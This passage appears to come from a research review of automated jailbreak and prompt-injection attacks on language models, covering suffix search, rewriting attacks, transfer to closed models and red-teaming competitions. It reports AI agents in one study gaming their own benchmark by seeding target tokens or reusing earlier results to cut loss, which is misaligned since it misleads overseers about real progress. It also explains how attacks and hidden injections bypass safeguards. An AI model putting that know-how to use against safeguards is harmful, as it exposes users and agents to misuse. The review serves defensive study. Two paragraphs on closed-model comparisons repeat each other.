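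They tested the prompts on seven closed models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models, using 200 HarmBench requests. Translation succeeded on an average of 82% of requests, with at most ten queries per request. The success rate was 43% for ten untranslated suffixes, 47% for TAP and 30% for PAIR.

The ablations suggest that ordinary rewording accounted for much of the attack's success. One translated suffix gave an average of 62%, and joining a second suffix to it raised the average to 68%. Rewording the request before translation added the remaining 13.5 points, the largest single gain. Translating directly, without the description, lowered the average by 5 points.

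None of these ablations removes the suffix, so a translator that simply wrote ten new versions of the request might also have done well. PAIR used the same model to write its prompts and did far worse, but its instructions were different. A test on GPT-4o mini gives better evidence that the suffix matters. Li and colleagues kept the translator fixed and varied the suffix. Five suffixes made on Llama 3.1 8B gave success rates from 43% to 66%, and five made on Llama 2 7B averaged 32%. If the translator had ignored the suffix, these figures should have been about equal. The main comparison used the best of these suffixes and again included GPT-4o mini, so the 82% is probably a little too high.

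The translations may also help explain why suffixes work. The translation of one suffix included two rules about writing style that were new to the researchers. Adding them to the handwritten template from Andriushchenko and colleagues raised its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 60.5% to 73.5%. This gives some support to the translation as an explanation, though the original suffix may have worked for a different reason.

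*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) produces a readable suffix without first generating a gibberish one. Like PEZ, it starts from soft tokens, but it feeds the optimised embeddings back into the target model as if they were a message and has the model summarise it, rather than rounding them to the nearest real tokens. The summary, a passage of up to 200 tokens that often looks like irrelevant business prose, becomes the suffix. If it fails, LARGO converts the passage back into embeddings and continues from there, for up to 15 rounds.

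These are the success rates on 200 AdvBench requests, using phrase matching plus a check that the reply contains keywords from the request.

| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | AdvPrompter | LARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 18% | 2% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 7% | 2% | 51% |
| Phi-3 4B | 55% | 76% | 8% | 79% |

On Llama 2 7B, LARGO's lead over GCG is within the margin of error, including under StrongREJECT, where LARGO scores 28% and GCG 25.5%. The lead is much larger on the 13-billion-parameter version. Li, Wang and Mao gave every attack the same number of search iterations, but the budgets were not equal, because one iteration of LARGO is a whole run of gradient descent, while one iteration of GCG changes a single token.

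A model might also comply simply because the irrelevant prose confuses it. As a check, the models also put random embeddings into words, which gave similar-looking passages. These worked on only 2% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 42% for the optimised ones. The comparison may be uneven, because the optimised attack could test up to 15 passages per request and the paper doesn't state how many the random version got. If it got one, 15 independent tries at 2% would have reached about 26%. The optimisation probably still helps, but by less than 40 percentage points.

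### Proposing candidates during the search

In GCG, the gradient fills the shortlist and the loss picks the winner. A language model can take over the first job.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates*, replaced both the gradient and the loss with a method called ECLIPSE. An attacker model writes eight suffixes per round for up to 50 rounds, and a small classifier scores the harmfulness of the target's reply to each suffix from 0 to 1. The attacker model then receives up to ten earlier suffixes with their scores. Half are the best so far and half are chosen at random, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. By default, the attacker and the target are the same model.

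This is close to PAIR, except that only the suffix changes and the request stays the same. ECLIPSE succeeded on an average of 92% of requests across three open-weight models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.4 times GCG's rate. It tested at most 400 suffixes per request, compared with GCG's 256,000. The language model proposes much better candidates than GCG, most of whose candidates are hopeless. However, the scores used in the search are less reliable than they look, because the classifier reads the reply without the request and can reward a harmful answer to a different question.

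*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's loss and replaces only the gradient, using a diffusion language model instead. This kind of model fills in blanks in any order rather than writing from left to right, so it can suggest tokens at any position that fit the words on both sides.

The attack begins with a prompt of 80 blanks, and one step goes as follows.

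1. Pick 20 of the 80 positions at random.
2. For each, have the diffusion model list its 32 most likely tokens, which gives 640 possible changes.
3. Draw a tenth of them, or 64 candidates.
4. Fill any remaining blanks in each candidate with a quick draft, because the target model can't read blanks.
5. Compute the target string's loss for each completed draft, add a penalty for high perplexity, and keep the token from the best candidate. Discard the rest of the draft.

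Once the target model produces the target string, the search continues into a second phase, in which a judge scores full replies. The attack collects at least eight prompts and submits the best. These are the results on 48 JailbreakBench requests, scored by HarmBench's classifier.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 4% | 6% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 25% | 33% | 98% |
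| Mistral 7B | 77% | 42% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 21% | 17% | 71% |

The comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage. Turbal and colleagues compressed the target models to save memory and stopped every attack after an hour. On the uncompressed Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 25% of the time. GCG also had no second phase, and Liao and Sun's results show how much GCG improves when a judge can pick among many of its suffixes.

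The diffusion model seems to improve the search. On Llama 3 8B, its lowest loss averaged 0.07, compared with 0.29 for GCG, although 80 free tokens give the search more room than GCG's usual 20. Fluent proposals alone were not enough, since the target model never produced the target string when Turbal and colleagues chose among them at random instead of by loss. Removing the drafts cut the final success rate from 85% to 65%.

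### An AI agent that designs the algorithm

In *Claudini* (2026), the language model programs new search methods instead of writing suffixes itself. The researchers gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 earlier search methods. In each round, the agent proposed a new method, implemented it, ran it with a fixed amount of compute and used the result to plan the next one.

In the main task, which was harmless, the search had to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten particular tokens, drawn at random from its vocabulary. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the loss measures only how well the search works. The researchers removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts of the earlier methods and used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to tune the settings of the 25 best methods.

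These are average losses on new random targets, where lower is better. I-GCG is a variant of GCG that computes the gradient differently, and its tuned version had the lowest average of the earlier methods.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
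| I-GCG, tuned | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Agent's method (version 82) | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The agent's method has by far the lowest loss on Qwen2.5 and also does well on Llama 3, which the agent never used during development. On Llama 2, it does no better than plain GCG, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

Tuning alone brought GCG's average loss down to 3.3 (second row), about the same as the best untuned method published since. Some of the improvements claimed for newer attacks, including hybrids, may therefore come from better settings. This caveat applies to every comparison with "ordinary GCG" in earlier sections.

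To test how much the agent invented, the researchers repeated the experiment with GCG as the only starting method. The best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when the agent had the full library. The agent still had internet access without the library, and it found and used another published method. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the best loss was 6.03 starting from GCG alone and 1.06 with the full library.

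Most of the progress came from recombining known parts. The winning line merged two versions of a method that optimises soft tokens and gradually forces them towards real ones, added a gradient-rescaling technique from another paper, and then went through 46 versions that changed only the settings. The newer ideas were mostly ways to restart a stuck search, such as replacing a few tokens at random after a long spell without progress. The search on Birch needed this kind of change when it stuck at "fern ivy".

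Some of the agents' improvements were spurious. GPT-5.5 put the ten target tokens into the 15-token starting text. That gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets without improving the search, and the researchers excluded it. In a different experiment, Claude ran out of real improvements and began lengthening the suffix and reusing earlier results, which lowered the training loss but didn't help on new requests.

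A low loss on random tokens doesn't guarantee a good jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, one of the strongest attacks in earlier comparisons, ranked near the bottom here when it ran without its handwritten template and its focus on the first word. But the agent's methods did carry over to at least one practical attack, on a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to ignore instructions hidden in documents. With a suffix in the document, the best of them made the model output one harmless word in all 50 tests, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82%. In a separate experiment, the agent designed attacks that got past an open-weight safety classifier much more often than any earlier method.

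### Readable text and the two families

Prompt translation, LARGO and the diffusion attack all beat GCG while staying readable, so fluency doesn't always lower the success rate, as early attempts at readable suffixes and AdvPrompter's results on Llama 2 had suggested. Length probably explains part of the difference. A readable text allows fewer sensible choices at each position, but it can have more positions. By a rough count that ignores how each choice affects the others, 32 choices at each of 80 positions give about 10^120 combinations, more than the 10^90 for a 20-token suffix drawn from Llama 2's whole vocabulary. LARGO's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300.

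Using a language model doesn't guarantee readable text. Without the perplexity penalty, the diffusion attack's average perplexity on Llama 3 8B rose from 78 to 949, and its success rate behind a perplexity filter fell from 85% to 17%.

Readable prompts can still be easy for a safety classifier to catch. Turbal and colleagues used Llama Guard to filter prompts before they reached the target models. On Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 92% to zero and PAIR's from 25% to 2%. The diffusion attack also fell to zero on Llama 3 8B, but recovered to 88% when its loss included a term for fooling Llama Guard. The other attacks had no such term, so the test is better evidence that adapting to a filter helps than that the diffusion method is inherently stealthier.

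AmpleGCG and the agent's algorithms still produce suffixes from gradients, so they belong with suffix search, but several of the other attacks fit neither family. ECLIPSE produces a suffix through PAIR's loop of guesses and scores, and the diffusion attack uses GCG's loop to write a whole new prompt. A developer checking whether a robustness test covers such attacks will learn little from the labels "suffix" and "rewriting". It is more useful to know whether the attacker could see gradients, probabilities or only replies, and whether the attack adapted to the defence.

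## Closed models: transfer experiments, direct attacks and competitions

Against a closed model, GCG works only by transfer, while PAIR and TAP can query the model itself. A comparison of GCG and PAIR on a closed model therefore varies two things at once, because PAIR's text is readable rather than gibberish and only PAIR uses the target's replies to improve its attack. If PAIR beats GCG on Alder when Alder's weights are secret, readable text may work better against Alder, or PAIR may have won only because it could use 90 of Alder's replies.

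A comparison on a closed model therefore mixes two differences. PAIR's text is readable, unlike GCG's gibberish, and PAIR also uses the target's replies to improve its prompts, whereas GCG uses no information from the target. If PAIR beats GCG on Alder when Alder's weights are secret, readable text may work better against Alder, or PAIR may have won only because it could use 90 of Alder's replies.

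Some suffix attacks don't rely on transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, ran a random search directly on GPT-4 Turbo using its token probabilities. The hybrids EnJa and TASO also had some success against versions of GPT-4, but those tests didn't isolate what the suffix contributed.

### The 2023 results and attempts to repeat them

Zou and colleagues tried their universal suffixes on five commercial chatbots, using 388 AdvBench requests that had played no part in the search.

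| Target model | Unaltered request | One suffix, on average | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures, 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, are in the last column, where the attacker tries each of a small set of suffixes once. If three suffixes each worked independently on 47.4% of requests, at least one would work on 1 − 0.526³, or 85%, so the extra tries could explain the whole increase on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues also joined three suffixes into one long suffix, which takes a single try. It worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% to GPT-4, fewer than an ordinary suffix.

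Vicuna and Guanaco may have been lucky choices as source models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this helps explain why suffixes optimized on it worked on OpenAI's models.

Later tests found much less transfer to GPT-4. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues optimised a separate suffix on Vicuna for each of 100 requests. The suffixes succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. PAIR, which could query both models, succeeded 71% and 34% of the time. Chao and colleagues attributed GCG's low rates mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, but their use of a newer version of GPT-4 and only one source model may have mattered as much.

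Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open-weight models and found it poor and inconsistent. Models that had learned to refuse by imitating examples were easy to attack with suffixes, while models trained on comparisons between replies, as in RLHF, were very hard to jailbreak even when the search ran directly on them. The study includes no closed models, but their developers mostly use comparisons too, which is a reason to expect suffixes to transfer to them less well than in 2023.

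### Transfer to newer closed models

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer on models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking but distinct from it. The attacker hides an instruction in emails or documents that an AI agent reads and can act on, for example by sending a message. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. The instruction may be one that the agent would follow if its user gave it, so refusal training isn't necessarily what prevents an attack from succeeding.

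Software checks whether the agent actually sent the message or deleted the file, so the task's final success rate doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of a reply.

Hofer and colleagues used GCG on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B to optimise 15 tokens before the hidden instruction and 15 after it, then tested the results on seven other models. A single-task attack targets one situation, while a universal attack has to work across many.

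| Target model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Whether an attack transfers seems to depend much more on the target being from the same family as the source model than on its size, perhaps because the Qwen models share training data and divide text into the same tokens. The attacks still worked about a quarter of the time on the largest Qwen model, which has almost sixty times as many parameters as the source.

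The rates would be lower still on a random set of tasks, because Hofer and colleagues included only attacks that had worked on the source model at least some of the time. But they used one source model with four billion parameters, while Zou and colleagues optimised on several models at once. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that using several source models might improve transfer to other families.

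The most useful figures on jailbreaks proper come from *TrapSuffix*, a paper about a defence. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GCG designed for transfer to prepare suffixes on three undefended open-weight models, then sent the suffixes to closed models. They counted a reply as a success if GPT-4o scored it above 5 for harm.

| Source model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
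|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 11% | 20% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Vicuna, which had been useful in 2023, was the worst source model for all three target models. Llama 3, whose safety training is much stronger than Vicuna's, was the best on average. Only Gemini complied with as many as a fifth of the requests.

These rates are hard to reconcile with those of Xiao, Wei and colleagues, who used what appears to be the same transfer method and succeeded on 63% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Du and colleagues succeeded on 14% at best. The two groups used different source models, requests and judges, so a transfer rate for "GCG against GPT-3.5" means very little without those details.

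### Whether a broader search helps

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, asked whether GCG is inefficient because it follows one suffix for 500 steps. Their version makes ten runs of 30 steps, continues four of the results for another 50 steps each, and picks one suffix from all those produced. The total is still 500 steps (300 + 200).

Xiao and colleagues also changed how the search picks a suffix. Ordinary GCG takes the one with the lowest average loss over the training requests. They argue that easy requests can dominate that average, so their rule also considers how many requests have a low loss and how high the loss is on the hardest ones. They optimised suffixes on Llama 2 7B with 20 HarmBench requests, tested them on 200, and repeated everything three times.

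| Target model | Ordinary GCG | Broad search, new rule only for which runs to continue | Broad search, new rule only for the final choice | New rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | 54.3% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 50.2% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Average of seven targets | 52.5% | 57.0% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

The broad search clearly helped, but most of the gain appears only when the new rule chooses the final suffix, so the title overstates the importance of breadth. A broad search produces more than a dozen finished suffixes, and an attacker who picks among them by average loss gains much less. Liao and Sun had found something similar on single models, where GCG kept discarding suffixes that worked.

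The method also raised success on Llama 2 itself, from 43.7% to 78.7%, so it seems to find stronger suffixes in general, and these also work better on other models. But more searching on Llama 2 barely helped against Gemma 7B, an open-weight model, where ordinary GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time and the broad version 7.2%.

The 56.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is hard to compare with the 7.7% that Hofer and colleagues measured on Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Flash-Lite is the cheapest model in its family, Flash is larger, and the tasks differ. The main comparison also omits results for unaltered requests. If Flash-Lite answers many HarmBench requests without any attack, part of the 56.7% is not due to the suffix.

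### What predicts transfer

Because transfer varies this much, it would help to know in advance which suffixes will transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on four small open-weight models, 100 times per model for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, which gave 990,000 results per model.

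They measured three things with the refusal direction, the internal signal that tends to be strong when a model is about to refuse.

- Refusal connectivity is the strength of the signal for the request alone.
- Suffix push is how far the suffix lowers the signal.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in any other direction.

Suppose a model has only two activations and the refusal direction points along the first. A request gives (10, 2), and the same request with a suffix gives (4, 5). The refusal connectivity is 10, the suffix push is 10 − 4 = 6, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

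Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. Ball and colleagues report that, with the other measures at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in suffix push raised the log-odds of success by 1.06 for Llama 3.2 1B and 3.61 for Llama 2 7B. This multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and 37, respectively. If a suffix had a 1% chance of working on a request, the same increase would raise that chance to about 3% on the first model and 27% on the second. On Vicuna, the request's own refusal connectivity mattered more than the suffix.

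The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success, while the three internal measures and their interactions explained between 19% and 69%. A suffix optimised for a request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another fraud request than on one about malware.

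These results all concern transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between one pair of models, in both directions. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak, and suffix push again predicted success. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to detect any effect. Du and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3 was a better source than Vicuna. A suffix strong enough to overcome good safety training may also overcome weak training.

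Ball and colleagues also tried to use the correlation by adding a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the share of request–suffix pairs that succeeded from 1.38% to 2.14%, but too strong a reward lowered it below 1.38%. This supports a causal role for suffix push, but it helps an attacker little, especially against a closed model, where nobody outside the company can measure suffix push.

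A suffix's loss seems to be a poor guide to how well it transfers to other requests. In tests on Mistral 7B, *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the best-transferring suffix worked on 93.1% of other requests, although its loss of 2.04 was higher than that of suffixes GCG's own criterion counts as successful. Suffixes from a ten-step search transferred to 30% of other requests, and those from a 500-step search to 36%. Mistral 7B has weak safety training, and the other models tested were much less vulnerable, so some of that 30% may come from requests that hardly needed a suffix. Even so, the remaining 490 steps added only 6 percentage points, which fits the case for many short runs.

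### When the source is the target's parent

Many closed services run fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download. A bank might take an open-weight model, train it further on its own documents and offer the result as a chatbot. An attacker who knows or guesses the original model has an unusually good source model for transfer attacks.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with eight released chat models and five fine-tuned versions of each, made with public data on subjects such as coding and mathematics. They ran GCG on each released model and tried the resulting prompts on its fine-tuned versions. Success rates ranged from 9% for the Llama 2 13B family to 40% for Baichuan 2 7B, compared with 30% to 70% when they ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned models. An attacker without access to the fine-tuned models therefore achieved between about a third and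 a little over half of the direct attack's success rate, much as with the larger Qwen models in the prompt-injection study.

They then optimized the attack for transfer. They fine-tuned four versions of the parent model, recorded which prompts also worked on them, and used the difference in the parent's activations between prompts that transferred and prompts that didn't to guide a new search. The method succeeded on a held-out fifth version between 63% and 89% of the time, depending on the model family.

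Some of that improvement probably comes from the search rather than the guidance. The new method evolves a population of suffixes, which can start from handwritten jailbreak text, whereas GCG starts from filler. AutoDAN, which also evolves handwritten text but uses no guidance, reached 79% on the DeepSeek family, compared with 17% for GCG and 89% for the new method. On the Llama 2 models, though, AutoDAN reached at most 6% and the new method at least 63%, so the guidance or some other part of the method must matter a great deal there.

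Du and colleagues tested suffixes on three base models and on versions fine-tuned with their own defence, which trains a model to mislead suffix searches. The suffixes worked well on the base models and never on the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that even light fine-tuning changes a model enough to make old suffixes useless. But they tested no version with ordinary fine-tuning, so the result shows only that the defence stopped these suffixes. A company that merely trains an open model on its customer records should expect results closer to those of Tan and colleagues.

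### Attacking the closed model directly

Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP, with GPT-5 as the attacker model. It could query each target and read the replies.

| Target model | GCG, single-task | GCG, universal | TAP, single-task | TAP, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | under 1% (transfer) | under 1% (transfer) | 4.5% | 4.7% |

These rates cover all 80 combinations of a user's task and a hidden instruction, so GCG's are lower than in the transfer table, which left out the failures. On GPT-5, TAP's lead could be due entirely to its access to the model. On Qwen3-4B, GCG had the weights and still succeeded only half as often as TAP, so access can't be the whole explanation. Hofer and colleagues think the wording of an injection matters more than the exact tokens. GCG's gradient also seems to have helped little, since a version that chose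 its candidates at random did about as well.

However, the ranking on Qwen3-4B depends on the attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG. Single-task TAP fell less, to 36.6%.

Hofer and colleagues ran each attack on GPT-5 four times from different starting points and tested each result six times. The average success rate was under 5%, but universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations, and single-task TAP on about 14%. For an agent that handles bank transfers, the at-least-once rate is probably more relevant than the average. The universal attack never worked on GPT-5 in a set of travel tasks it had not trained on.

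GPT-5 also failed differently from the small models. Injections that simply claimed authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, while GPT-5 mostly ignored them and went on with the user's task, or asked the user a question before doing anything. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the document it was reading, so a filter that looks for gibberish or commands would have trouble catching them.

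In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) ran both PAIR and a suffix attack on GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model. The suffix attack, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines a handwritten template with random search. It optimises directly on the target model, so it needs no transfer. They used the 100 JailbreakBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4.1 gave the reply the top score for harm.

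| Target model | PAIR | Template and random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 63% |

The two attacks did equally well on the open-weight models, but PAIR did far better on the closed one. It also did better on GPT-4.1 mini under each of five defences the researchers tried. Against their own defence, which trains the model to work out the purpose of a request before answering, PAIR still succeeded 40% of the time, while the suffix attack never did.

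PAIR's lead is probably due in part to the random search it was compared with, which Yeo and colleagues stopped after 200 steps. The better search in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* reached 98% on the same model, which would tie with PAIR. Either kind of attack can evidently jailbreak the model nearly every time, provided it can query the model.

Transferred suffixes did far worse on this model. Du and colleagues got between 3% and 11% on GPT-4.1 mini with requests from the same benchmark, even with a lower cut-off for harm. The gap between 11% and 63% is larger than the gap between 63% and 98%, which suggests that losing access to the target reduces success more than using suffixes does. The handwritten template also contributes to the 63%, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

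Almost all the evidence on models from 2026 comes from direct attacks, such as Franco's tests of PAIR and TAP. The newest models in the transfer experiments described here are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so any estimate of how well a GCG suffix would work against the current generation is an extrapolation.

### Competitions and expert testing

A large public prompt injection competition, run by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, bears on whether PAIR's advantage comes from readable text or from access to the target model. Hofer and colleagues report that 95 attacks from the competition that had succeeded against a Qwen model transferred to none of the closed models. Competitors chose their own methods, and most presumably wrote in ordinary language, so readable attacks can fail to transfer just as GCG's do. Running TAP on Qwen3-4B and trying the finished prompts on GPT-5 would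 be worthwhile, because it would compare the two methods under the same conditions.

Matt Fredrikson is one of the inventors of GCG, and his company, Gray Swan, runs an arena in which more than 15,000 people have tried to break AI systems for prize money. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 2026, reports that he described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". CyberScoop's summary doesn't name the attack or the models, or give a success rate. The description fits the 2023 experiments, when GPT-4 was a frontier model. If he meant those experiments, his account doesn't conflict with the low rates on GPT-5.

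He may have had something newer in mind, since the interview also covers attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. Hofer and colleagues cite one from 2026, AutoInject, which writes suffixes for prompt injection and had high success rates on several frontier models. So suffixes can still transfer, and GCG's poor results may be due more to its search method than to suffixes as such.

The Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs, which AI Singapore and a national cybersecurity programme organised in 2024, had a track limited to automated jailbreaks. That track is therefore more relevant to how well an attack can run without a person than to what a determined attacker would do.

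Government testers have had similar success to the competitors, though jailbreaks are taking them longer to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that his team found a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, for every frontier model it tested. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Requests about biological weapons took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

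Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, and he credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues had found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak, but they used automated attacks, so both results can be right. Ability may help a target resist a fixed attacker model, while the developer's safeguards are the main obstacle for an expert with hours to work.

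Anthropic released two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 with unusually heavy safeguards. According to *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* (Wilson, 2026), people bypassed at least some of these safeguards within about a week, and the White House responded with an export control directive.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, later tested Fable 5 and three other frontier models under identical conditions. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, described the results in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The jailbreaks relied mostly on social engineering and pressure. Scrambled characters and other ways of disguising the text added only a little. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce detailed and relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm, such as building ransomware.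 A few worked in as many as four areas.

Each jailbreak cost less than $300 in fees to find, according to The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that revise the prompt after a refusal and try again, such as PAIR, TAP and repeated attempts by a person. Gleave therefore presents the test as a minimum standard that any released model should pass. The test also shows that readable prompts can jailbreak a 2026 model without round-by-round feedback, though the testers still had to query the models to learn which prompts worked.
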